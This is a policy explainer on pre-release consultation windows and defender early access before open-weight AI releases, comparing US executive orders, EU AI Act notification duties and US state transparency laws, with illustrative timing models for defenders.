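# Government consultation windows and defender early access before open-weight AI releases

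## What a pre-release window is and what publishing weights changes

A pre-release window is a fixed period in which people outside the company that built an AI model can use it before its public release. They may be government testers, or people who maintain browsers, operating systems and the systems that run banks and power grids, and who want to find security flaws in their own software before anyone else does.

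They get access to the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds to any input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and modify it. A model is closed, or hosted, if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests over the internet, and open-weight if anyone can download them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source" because companies that publish weights often hold back the training data and code, so outsiders can change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. There are many steps between fully closed and fully open, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, draws the important line at the point where the public can download the weights.

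A pre-release window can mean either of two arrangements, and a country could have one without the other. A consultation window informs the government by letting it examine the model and comment on it, but doesn't let it forbid the release. Defender early access lets people who find and fix weaknesses in software and infrastructure use the model before its public release. *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, from the think tank IAPS, treats early access as one tool of a wider approach, in which a developer assesses what a model can do and then chooses whether to promote defenders' access to it, manage that access, or deny it by default.

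### Five rules, from notice to licence

A government has several options between leaving developers alone and licensing them. The quickest way to tell these options apart is to ask what happens if the government never responds.

| Rule | What the developer does | Who decides on release | If the government stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice only | Tells the government about the model | The developer | The developer releases when it likes |
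| Notice with access | Also lets the government test the model | The developer, on a date of its own choosing | Release goes ahead on that date, even if testing has barely begun |
| Access with a fixed delay | Gives access, then waits a set number of days | The developer, once the days have passed | The clock runs out and the developer may release |
| Review with conditions | Submits the model and meets any terms the reviewer sets | The developer, within the government's terms | It depends on the drafting: release without conditions, or a wait for the reviewer's finding |
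| Licence | Applies for permission | The government | No release |

Consultation windows and defender early access belong on the second and third rungs. The government or the defenders learn something, but the developer still makes the release decision. If the testers find something alarming, they can only tell the developer and warn the people who run exposed systems.

Real arrangements do not always fit on one rung. NIST, the US standards agency, once had agreements with the developers Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That wording sets no waiting period, so a company could hand over a model one day and release it the next. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 leans towards the third rung, with voluntary government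 access for up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no approval step, so an agency cannot block a release by failing to reply.

Officials and companies have discussed the upper rungs too. *Policy approaches*, part of the NTIA's 2024 US government report on open weights, includes an option for an agency to review and approve a model's licence terms before the developer releases the weights. This is a review with conditions, but the agency could presumably also refuse approval, which puts the option close to the top rung. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that OpenAI told the US Senate in 2023 that it favoured licensing or registration for the most capable models.

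For open weights, the second and third rungs differ more than they appear to. The developer of a closed model can still show an agency more than customers see after launch. Once weights are public, any official can download them like everybody else. Any benefit a government gets from an access rule must therefore come in the days before publication, and a rule that guarantees no such days amounts to little more than notice.

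### What publication changes

According to Zhang, the developer of a hosted model can still update the safety filters, cut off a user, monitor how people use the system, or shut it down after release. Such control can last for months, as Anthropic's handling of its strongest models for security work shows. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company at first let only chosen partners use a model called Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Six months later, on 6 October, it announced three tiers of access for security professionals who pass its checks, with newer models included.

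Publication ends all of that, because anyone can then copy the weights, pass them on and run them on hardware the developer will never see. Özcan and colleagues write that "open-weight AI models come with no undo button." Users can also remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples, until it stops refusing harmful requests. This takes little money or effort. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for another purpose. Licence terms offer little protection. Meta's prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. In an industry letter that argues against prohibition, Microsoft (2026) concedes that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

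Commey points out that removable safeguards on open weights can still deter casual misusers, who may lack the skill or patience to strip them. Hosted models are not fully secure, because a determined adversary can steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, or distil the model by training a copy on its outputs. But the host can still fix a vulnerability once somebody has found it.

This means a lot depends on testing before publication. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. If testers miss a problem in a hosted model, the host can correct it the following week, but neither the developer nor anyone else can do that for an open-weight model after release.

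Defence runs into the same deadline. Some preparation works whether or not attackers have the model: keeping backups, say, or dividing a network so that an intruder cannot roam through it. Finding and patching flaws before attackers find them is another matter. That head start exists only while attackers lack the model, so with open weights all of it has to happen before the publication date. Commey states the condition precisely. Defenders must have their protection in place before the public release, and also before adversaries obtain an adequate substitute by some other route. Suppose defenders deploy at a rate of μ per year, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ per year, both events are equally likely at any moment, and the window lasts τ years. The chance that a given defender makes it in time is then

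μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's illustrative values are 2.5 for μ, an average of about five months to deploy, and 0.95 for λ, an average of a little over a year to find a substitute. With these values, defenders have about an 18% chance of deploying in time if the window is 30 days, and about 42% if it is 90 days. Even an unlimited window would give them only a 72% chance, because some adversaries would find a substitute first. These percentages rest on assumed inputs that nobody has measured. Still, the formula shows that judging a window's length requires knowing how fast defenders can work.

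### Whether a window is worth having

The case for a window is that defenders have more to do than attackers. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game in which a defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker need only find the flaw and build an exploit. If both sides get the same new model, both speed up and the attacker still tends to finish first. The paper's success rates imply that an attacker with Mythos Preview needs about seven weeks on average to build a working exploit, while a defender with the same model needs about ten weeks to ship a patch. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker's average rises to nearly twelve weeks, so the defender is faster on average. In the full game, giving defenders the model early was the best policy in 80% to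 95% of simulated draws, and one calibration put the best window at about 168 days. The finding that early access helps is more reliable than the 168-day figure, because the success rates came from a panel of language models that played security experts and read benchmark results, the researchers chose the penalty for delay themselves, and attackers in the game cannot get the new model early. Every model in the calibration was also closed. The reasoning should still apply to open weights, since it depends on who has the model and when, but an open-weight developer who ends the window too soon cannot reopen it.

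Opponents of withholding reply that it may delay defenders more than attackers, because a state agency or a rich criminal group has ways to get a comparable model and a small hospital mostly does not. Commey shows that restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release of open weights with safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in the rest. These shares depend heavily on the ranges allowed for the assumptions, so they are not a forecast, but they are evidence against the view that a window is always right. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that open models reproduce a closed laboratory's capabilities some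 6 to 18 months later, which already gives the world a window to prepare. This is a strong point, but the lag helps only those defenders who can use the closed model in the meantime, and critics doubt that enough of them can. R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new* faults early-access programmes for favouring large, well-known companies. A defender-first window for open weights could easily repeat that fault, with the difference that everyone left out would get the model on the same day as the attackers.

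### How Mythos Preview brought the idea into US policy

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) suggested a 90-day window in which major software developers could use new AI tools to look for flaws in their own systems, before the idea became policy. An announcement about a closed model brought it to the US government's attention. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic said that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could start patching. Companies with early access then warned that the model could undermine the security of critical US infrastructure, as Lawfare recounts, and officials began to show interest in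 controls. By early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the White House was weighing a formal government role in vetting all new models before they reached the market, which would have sat near the top of the ladder. President Trump first delayed an order because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The order he signed on 2 June made the scheme voluntary and set the window at up to 30 days, down from 90 according to R&D World (2026). Officials finalised the framework in August but have not published it. It apparently leaves out open-weight models, as Tech Policy Press' *US government's AI risk review should apply to open weight models* points out.

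## Duties to notify a government about a model

A legal duty to notify a government about a model leaves the release date to the developer, so it is not a consultation window. But it can make one possible, since officials can't arrange to test a model they don't know about. Notification laws can also bind open-weight developers, whom the voluntary window under Executive Order 14409 apparently excludes.

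Whether these laws cover a model depends mainly on its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The laws write these numbers as powers of ten, so 10^26 operations is ten times 10^25. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. But compute only roughly tracks what a model can do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that it is an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities, but defend its use because companies can work it out without much trouble.

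### Executive Order 14110, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), which gave the US Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

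The order defined such a model as a broadly useful one, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the weights and similar numbers inside a model), that performs well at tasks posing a serious security risk. Its examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. A model also counted if somebody could easily modify it to do these things, and it counted even if the developer had added safeguards. This definition was sensible for open weights because users can remove the safeguards.

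Until the Commerce Department set more detailed criteria, the duty covered models trained using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report those too. A cluster at that threshold, running at full speed, would take just under 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

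Companies had to report on three subjects:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to find flaws and dangerous behaviour in a model, and what the company had done in response

NIST was to write guidance on red-teaming, and until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on a few named dangers, including the discovery of software vulnerabilities and the development of exploits for them. This is close to what a defender would want to know before a release. But the reports went to the federal government, and the reporting section had no provision for passing them on to the people who run exposed systems.

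The order set no deadline for individual models. Companies had to report "on an ongoing basis", and because they also had to report planned training, the first report could come before training began. The government received test results but not the model, and the company didn't have to wait for a reply before releasing it.

A company that planned to publish its weights had the same reporting duty as any other. Separately, the Commerce Department had 270 days to consult the public on the risks and benefits of open weights and recommend policies to the president. This led to the NTIA's 2024 report on open weights, which listed policy options. The consultation covered open weights in general and gave officials no chance to examine a particular model before release.

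President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary scheme but did not restore the duty.

### Which models the EU's duty covers

The European Union's AI Act also has a notification duty, and this one is in force and covers open-weight models. It applies to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks competently. The European Commission's guidelines generally count a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. A general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, a standard that rises as the field advances.

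According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the law as it stood in July 2026, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and it can change the threshold.

The compute total includes fine-tuning and the generation of private training data, even data the developer later throws away. If a training run uses 8 × 10^24 operations and the developer has used another 3 × 10^24 to generate private text for it, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. This puts the model over the threshold, although the training run alone would not have.

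Distillation, by contrast, could let a small open-weight model gain much of a larger model's skill while staying under 10^25 FLOP. A developer that trains a small model on a large one's outputs can leave out the compute used to train the large model, though it must count the compute used to generate any outputs that aren't public. The Commission could still designate the small model, but it would first have to find out about it on its own, which a notification duty is meant to make unnecessary.

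The AI Act's exemption for open-source models is narrow. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights and information on its architecture and use, doesn't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or prepare documentation for companies that build on the model. If the developer is outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. Developers that qualify must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

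None of this relief applies to a model with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers of open-source models in this class must notify the Commission, as other developers must.

Many open-weight models would fail the exemption's conditions. According to the guidelines, a licence isn't free and open-source if it limits the model to research or requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. A model also loses the exemption if people can only access it through a platform that charges them.

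Publishing weights for download counts as placing a model on the EU market, even if the download is free. The duties fall on the developer, not on the website that hosts the files. They apply wherever the developer is based, with one exception under the guidelines. If a developer outside the EU clearly rules out any use of its model there, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, that company takes on the duties. A developer can enforce such a ban on a hosted model by blocking customers, but with open weights the ban is only a licence term, and anyone in Europe can still download the files from a mirror.

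### What the notice contains, and when it is due

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after its model crosses the threshold or after it becomes known that the model will. The second trigger usually comes first, because companies plan large training runs and reserve the computers long in advance. The guidelines therefore tell developers to estimate the compute before the main run starts, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. If the estimate is below it, the developer must keep checking during the run.

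A training run of 2.5 × 10^25 operations, spread evenly over 100 days, would use 2.5 × 10^23 operations a day and reach 10^25 on day 40.

- If nobody foresaw the crossing, notice is due by day 54. There are still 46 days of training left.
- If the developer planned a 36-day run of 9 × 10^24 operations and decided on day 30 to extend it to 100 days, it knew on day 30 that the model would cross. Notice is due by day 44.
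- If the developer planned all 100 days from the start, its estimate was two and a half times the threshold before the first day. Notice is due within two weeks of that estimate, so by day 14 at the very latest.

The last case is the normal one. A company seems unlikely to use two and a half times the threshold by accident, so few developers should get near the outer limit of day 54.

If this developer publishes the weights on day 160, the Commission will have known about the model for at least 146 days, nearly five times the 30 days in Executive Order 14409. But the Commission may know very little about it. The developer must show in the notice that the model meets the threshold, which according to the guidelines means, in particular, estimating the compute to two significant figures and describing how it arrived at the estimate. An official can't tell from this whether the model can find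 flaws in a browser, and at the start of a run the developer doesn't know either.

The Commission learns more if the developer disputes the classification. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. It must then supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and the guidelines strongly advise it to add details of the architecture, data and training methods. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

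The Commission doesn't accept that a model falls outside the class because the developer has reduced the risk or plans to. A company that hosts its model behind strong filters is therefore treated the same as one that publishes the weights, which seems right because the test is about what a model can do. This approach also means that the developer need not say in its notice whether it intends to publish the weights, which might be what the Commission would most like to know.

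Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. An outsider could learn from the list that a model exists, but the article sets no deadline for adding a new model. It also doesn't require the Commission to pass a notice on to banks, hospitals or software maintainers.

The duty is also weaker once the weights are public. Someone who modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and the guidelines set that threshold at one third of the original training compute, or about 8.3 × 10^24 operations for the model in the example. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of this, so a person could download the model, remove its refusals and publish the result without having to notify the Commission. A high threshold is reasonable because regulators could not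 realistically pursue every hobbyist who fine-tunes a model, but it means such versions have to be addressed mainly in the original developer's assessment before release.

### The Code of Practice and its model report

Under Article 55 of the Act, companies that build models with systemic risk must also test them (including with adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives these companies a way to show that they comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

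The Code requires much more of its signatories than Article 52 does. According to the Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025), signatories must submit a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before placing a model on the market. The report describes the model, the risks the company found and what it did about them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says signatories must also go through the Code's risk process before releasing a new model and before a significant update.

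For an open-weight release, this report is the more useful one, because by then the company has a finished model and test results to describe. However, "before" sets no minimum gap, so a company could send the report one day and publish the weights the next.

ALLAI mentions staged access to the model among the safety measures a company can adopt under the Code. A signatory could therefore give defenders its model some weeks before publishing the weights and describe this in its report as a way of reducing risk. This would be voluntary defender early access under an existing European framework.

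A company that doesn't sign the Code must show by other means that it meets its duties. The guidelines suggest that it compare its measures with the Code's, and warn that it may face more requests for information and model access. This is a real incentive to sign, but the Article 52 notice is the only pre-release report clearly required of every developer above the threshold.

### What the Commission can do since August 2026

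The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists the main powers: the AI Office can request information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce risks and, in serious cases, ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Lawfare notes that an evaluation can extend to source code.

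The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to any company with turnover below €500 million, so a small open-weight developer risks a larger share of its turnover than a large company does. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the European Commission.

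The European Commission says in an FAQ that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", discussions with a company about how it meets the rules. The office may use these formal powers if the discussions don't settle its concerns. Article 78, the Act's confidentiality rule, covers the information a company hands over.

The Commission's strongest power over an open-weight model is far more useful before publication than after, because nobody can recall published weights.

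It is less clear whether the Commission can act that early. The guidelines refer to requests for access "throughout the entire model lifecycle", which they count from the start of the main training run. They also encourage companies to cooperate informally with the AI Office during training. On this reading, officials could receive a notice on day 14, open discussions, and ask to test the model before anyone publishes the weights. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

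Even if the Commission's reading is correct, the notice doesn't give it access to the model or start a waiting period. The Commission has to request access, and Article 52 doesn't require the developer to delay the release while officials decide. If the Commission doesn't reply, the developer can publish. A consultation window would require a new rule, though the Commission already has everything else it needs to set one up.

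### What California and New York require at release

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the old federal order. A developer above it must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new model. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which could give officials some idea of a model before its release.

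The law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so it covers open weights. But a developer can publish the transparency report at the same time as the weights, so the state may not see the report before attackers do.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments to bring it close to California's law. Like that law, the amended Act appears to require developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a model. The 100-day run in the example used a quarter of 10^26 operations, so neither state would require a report on that model at release, although the developer would have notified the EU months earlier.

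| Law | Trigger | What the developer reports | Deadline | Access or delay | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Training plans, custody and security of the weights, red-teaming results | Ongoing, from the planning stage | Neither | Same duty, plus a separate public consultation on policy |
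| EU AI Act, Article 52 | More than 10^25 operations, by presumption | Estimated compute and how the developer worked it out | Two weeks after the model crosses the line, or after it becomes known that it will | No automatic access and no delay; the Commission can request access | Same duty; the open-source exemption doesn't apply |
| EU Code of Practice (signatories only) | Release of a model with systemic risk | The model, its risks and the measures against them | Before release | No approval step | Same duty |
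| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Public transparency report, with risk summaries from large developers | Before or at release | Neither | Same duty |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | Public report similar to California's | Before or at release | Neither | Apparently the same duty |

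## The United States' 30-day access window

Unlike a notification duty, Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gives the US government access to a model and time to test it, provided the developer agrees. The framework that officials then built apparently leaves out open weights, so the evidence on how the window works concerns closed models. The window's design still matters for open weights, because anyone who wanted a similar window for them would probably start from Section 3.

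### The order, step by step

The order gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the scheme. They were the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA, which helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure).

Their first task was to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The tests described in the Federal Register text concern only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but dangerous in biology would presumably not be covered. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no guarantee of seeing its own model's results.

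The NSA director, who must consult other officials, then makes the designation. Read strictly, the order only lets the director set the threshold. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists interprets the power as covering individual models too, which is probably what the drafters meant, since the order gives that job to nobody else. The federation objects that one official both writes the standard and applies it, and that no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for funding, check the assessments while cleared agencies keep the final decision. It concedes that this would take extra time and resources, and the time could be hard to find in a 30-day window.

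The threshold is also difficult to set well. In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight* (Council on Foreign Relations), Nguyen points out that a model that looks unremarkable on its own could become a potent cyber tool once connected to other software and live infrastructure. Dangerous systems escape testing if the definition is too narrow, while the few qualified testers run out of time if it is too broad. The problem would be worse for open-weight models, because testers would have to allow for whatever tools and extra training others might add later.

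Everything after that depends on the developer, which can ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation but doesn't have to. The order sets no deadline for the government's answer.

If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. A developer that offers only five days is still within the scheme. The developer and the government also jointly choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure. The order sets no criteria for choosing these partners, which has caused disputes, and no deadline for the two sides to agree.

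Section 3 of the order ends by stating that nothing in it "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing, publishing or releasing AI models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes this language as explicitly prohibiting such requirements, which slightly overstates its effect. The clause stops officials from citing section 3 as their authority to require a licence, but section 5 preserves any authority agencies already have under other laws, and Congress could still create a licensing requirement by statute. The clause also applies to open weights, because it mentions publication as well as release and isn't limited to covered models.

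Section 5 also denies everyone a right to enforce the order in court. If officials took 45 days over a model, the developer couldn't sue to hold them to 30. The developer could release the model anyway, because the order sets no penalty for that.

### Where the 30 days end

News coverage in June gave the impression that the 30 days end when the public gets the model. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reported government access to models "30 days before their public release", and Washington Technology wrote of "30 days of pre-public access". The lawyers Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026) used the same shorthand in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, which described a review "before public release".

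The order's text instead has developers give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted ...". The word "other" makes the government the first trusted partner, so the 30 days end when the next partner gets the model. Ferren and Nguyen read it this way, as does the lobbying firm BGR (2026) in its summary of the order.

In this example, the government uses its full 30 days. Partners get the model for the last ten of those days under the first reading, but for a separate 30 days under the second.

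| | If the 30 days end at public release | If they end at release to partners, as in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The government gets the model | The government gets the model |
| Day 20 | Partners get it too | Only the government has it |
| Day 30 | The public gets it | Partners get it |
| Day 60 | The public has had it for a month | The public gets it |
| Partners' head start | 10 days | 30 days |

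The total delay on the order's wording has at least three parts. Suppose officials need *d* days to decide whether the model is covered, the government then has access for *g* days, and partners have it for *p* days before the public does. The time from the developer's first request to public release is then

T = d + g + p

Only *g*, the government's access period, has a limit, at 30 days. If designation takes two weeks and partners get 45 days, the total is 14 + 30 + 45 = 89 days. The wait is longer if the two sides still disagree about who the partners should be when the government's period ends. A developer can shorten the wait by withdrawing from the scheme, but one that completes it could easily wait three months.

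The order also sets no minimum for *p*. A developer could give partners the model in the morning, release it to everyone else that afternoon, and still comply.

For defenders, *p* matters most. With Commey's illustrative values, they have an 18% chance of deploying in time with 30 days of access, about 7% with ten days and about 31% with 60. The days when only the government holds the model don't help a hospital or a browser maker unless officials pass on what they find. The order directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that validates software flaws and coordinates patches, which gives officials a channel for sharing their findings. Adversaries can also use the government-only days to look for a substitute.

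The partner stage can be long. Partners had had access to Claude Mythos Preview for six months when Anthropic announced wider access. The partner stage for a closed model often has no clear end, because the developer can admit users group by group, whereas open weights have a single publication date. A similar order for open-weight models would give defenders a reliable head start only if it set a minimum partner period, which Executive Order 14409 doesn't do.

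Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release timelines should account for up to 30 days of government access. Given the order's wording, they should probably allow time for the partners too. Hayes and colleagues warn that companies that use frontier models but don't develop them could also have to wait for new capabilities.

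### From 90 days to 30

Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the May draft in full. The draft had the same structure, giving the government up to 90 days of access before release to "other trusted partners". It already contained the clause about licensing, so critics didn't win that clause as a concession after the first signing fell through. Coverage of the draft also confused release to partners with public release. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* (2026) reported that agencies would study new models for 90 days before the public got them.

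Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and the presidential adviser David Sacks had all spoken to him since the previous evening. According to Gizmodo, Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating and that any federal review could slow them down and benefit China. But OpenAI reportedly supported the order (PPC Land, 2026), and more than 60 conservative leaders, including Steve Bannon, had urged Trump to sign it.

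An industry source told Axios that people were asking whether the 90-day window would stop companies from sharing a model with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests. The order's wording makes this a reasonable worry. If an allied government's testers count as "other trusted partners", they have to wait until the US government's window ends; otherwise, the order doesn't provide for them to get access before public release. Cutting the window to 30 days shortened the possible wait but didn't settle whether allies qualify.

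Some in industry pushed for 14 days, according to BGR. Senior aides then persuaded Trump that the administration couldn't put off a framework indefinitely, two officials told WIRED. He approved a 30-day version on the night of Monday 1 June, aides drafted the final language the next morning, and he signed it that day. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) calls the length of the window the only substantive difference from the May draft. BGR also found that the signed order adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the three departments must consult, where the draft had them consult the director of NIST directly.

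Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, judged that Sacks had won the dispute over delay but lost the larger one, because Trump signed practically the same document. That seems fair, though the shorter window does matter to a company with a launch date. The 30-day figure looks like a compromise between 90 and 14 days rather than an estimate of how long the tests take. It also fits poorly with the order's purpose. A former federal official who had seen the draft told CyberScoop that agencies wanted to test more thoroughly than before. Earlier evaluations had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, and the government now felt ready to examine a model alone. Testers working without the developer's help probably need more time, but they got a third of what the draft had offered.

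### What is known of the August framework

Officials finished the framework on time. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed its completion on 3 August without giving details. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Only the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the White House has not published the framework itself, so its terms are known only through people who attended briefings on 4 August and spoke to journalists anonymously.

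Axios' *Scoop* gives the fullest account. Its sources described a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. This definition excludes open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The definition is also looser than the order, which covers only cyber capabilities, whereas a national security risk could be almost anything. According to Axios, the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan (2026) the same in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The secret benchmark may give the NSA a more precise test. A developer that can't see the benchmark still has to ask whether its model is covered, although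 many companies with less advanced systems can apparently expect to be unaffected.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes the test results more useful, since an early version may be weaker than the finished product or behave differently, but it leaves little time to act on them. The order provided for developers to ask about models "under development", when they could still change the training in response to a bad result. If a company waits until the model is nearly ready, the wait for a designation uses up time before the planned launch.

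An open-weight developer can't fix its model after publication, so it would need testing of a near-final version even more than a closed developer does. It would also need time between the tests and the release to retrain the model and check it again.

During the 30 days, the model would sit in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Axios adds that "employees would be limited from accessing models" but doesn't specify whose employees. Nolan takes them to be the developer's own staff, and notes that many earlier proposals didn't address companies' internal use of unreleased models. If that is right, the framework goes further than the order, which doesn't limit what a developer does with its own model. It would also be awkward, because the developer's engineers are best placed to fix whatever the testers find. But the sentence could just as well refer to government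 employees, which would fit its placement alongside the storage and logging rules.

Several administration officials will carry out the review because the order divides the work among three departments and several advisers. The NSA director makes the final decision on whether a model is covered, but the press accounts don't identify who makes the final decision on the review's findings. One agency could tell a developer that its model is fine while another tells it the opposite. The scheme is voluntary, so the developer may ignore both, but a company that wants to cooperate would have trouble knowing when the process was complete.

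The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported.

### CAISI's testing agreements

The Commerce Department has its own testing centre, CAISSI, which is part of NIST and was called CAISI until the autumn of 2026. Axios pointed out in May that the leading developers were voluntarily submitting their models to it before the order, and this was part of Sacks's case that no order was needed.

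CAISI's tests and the 30-day window are separate arrangements, though people often lump them together. Unlike NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the order caps the length of the window and makes no provision for access after it closes. The order never mentions CAISI. It mentions NIST's director only as someone through whom the three departments consult the Commerce Secretary, and it assigns the secret benchmark and the designation to the national security agencies. PPC Land noted that under the May draft, companies that test with CAISI could end up in a second, classified process. The signed order leaves that possibility open.

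The centre is poorly equipped to take on more work. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 8 November 2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one eighth of its British counterpart's. Even if the centre did nothing else, it would have roughly $820,000 to spend in a 30-day window. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released its reports on how safely AI systems were performing. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

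Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or soften findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

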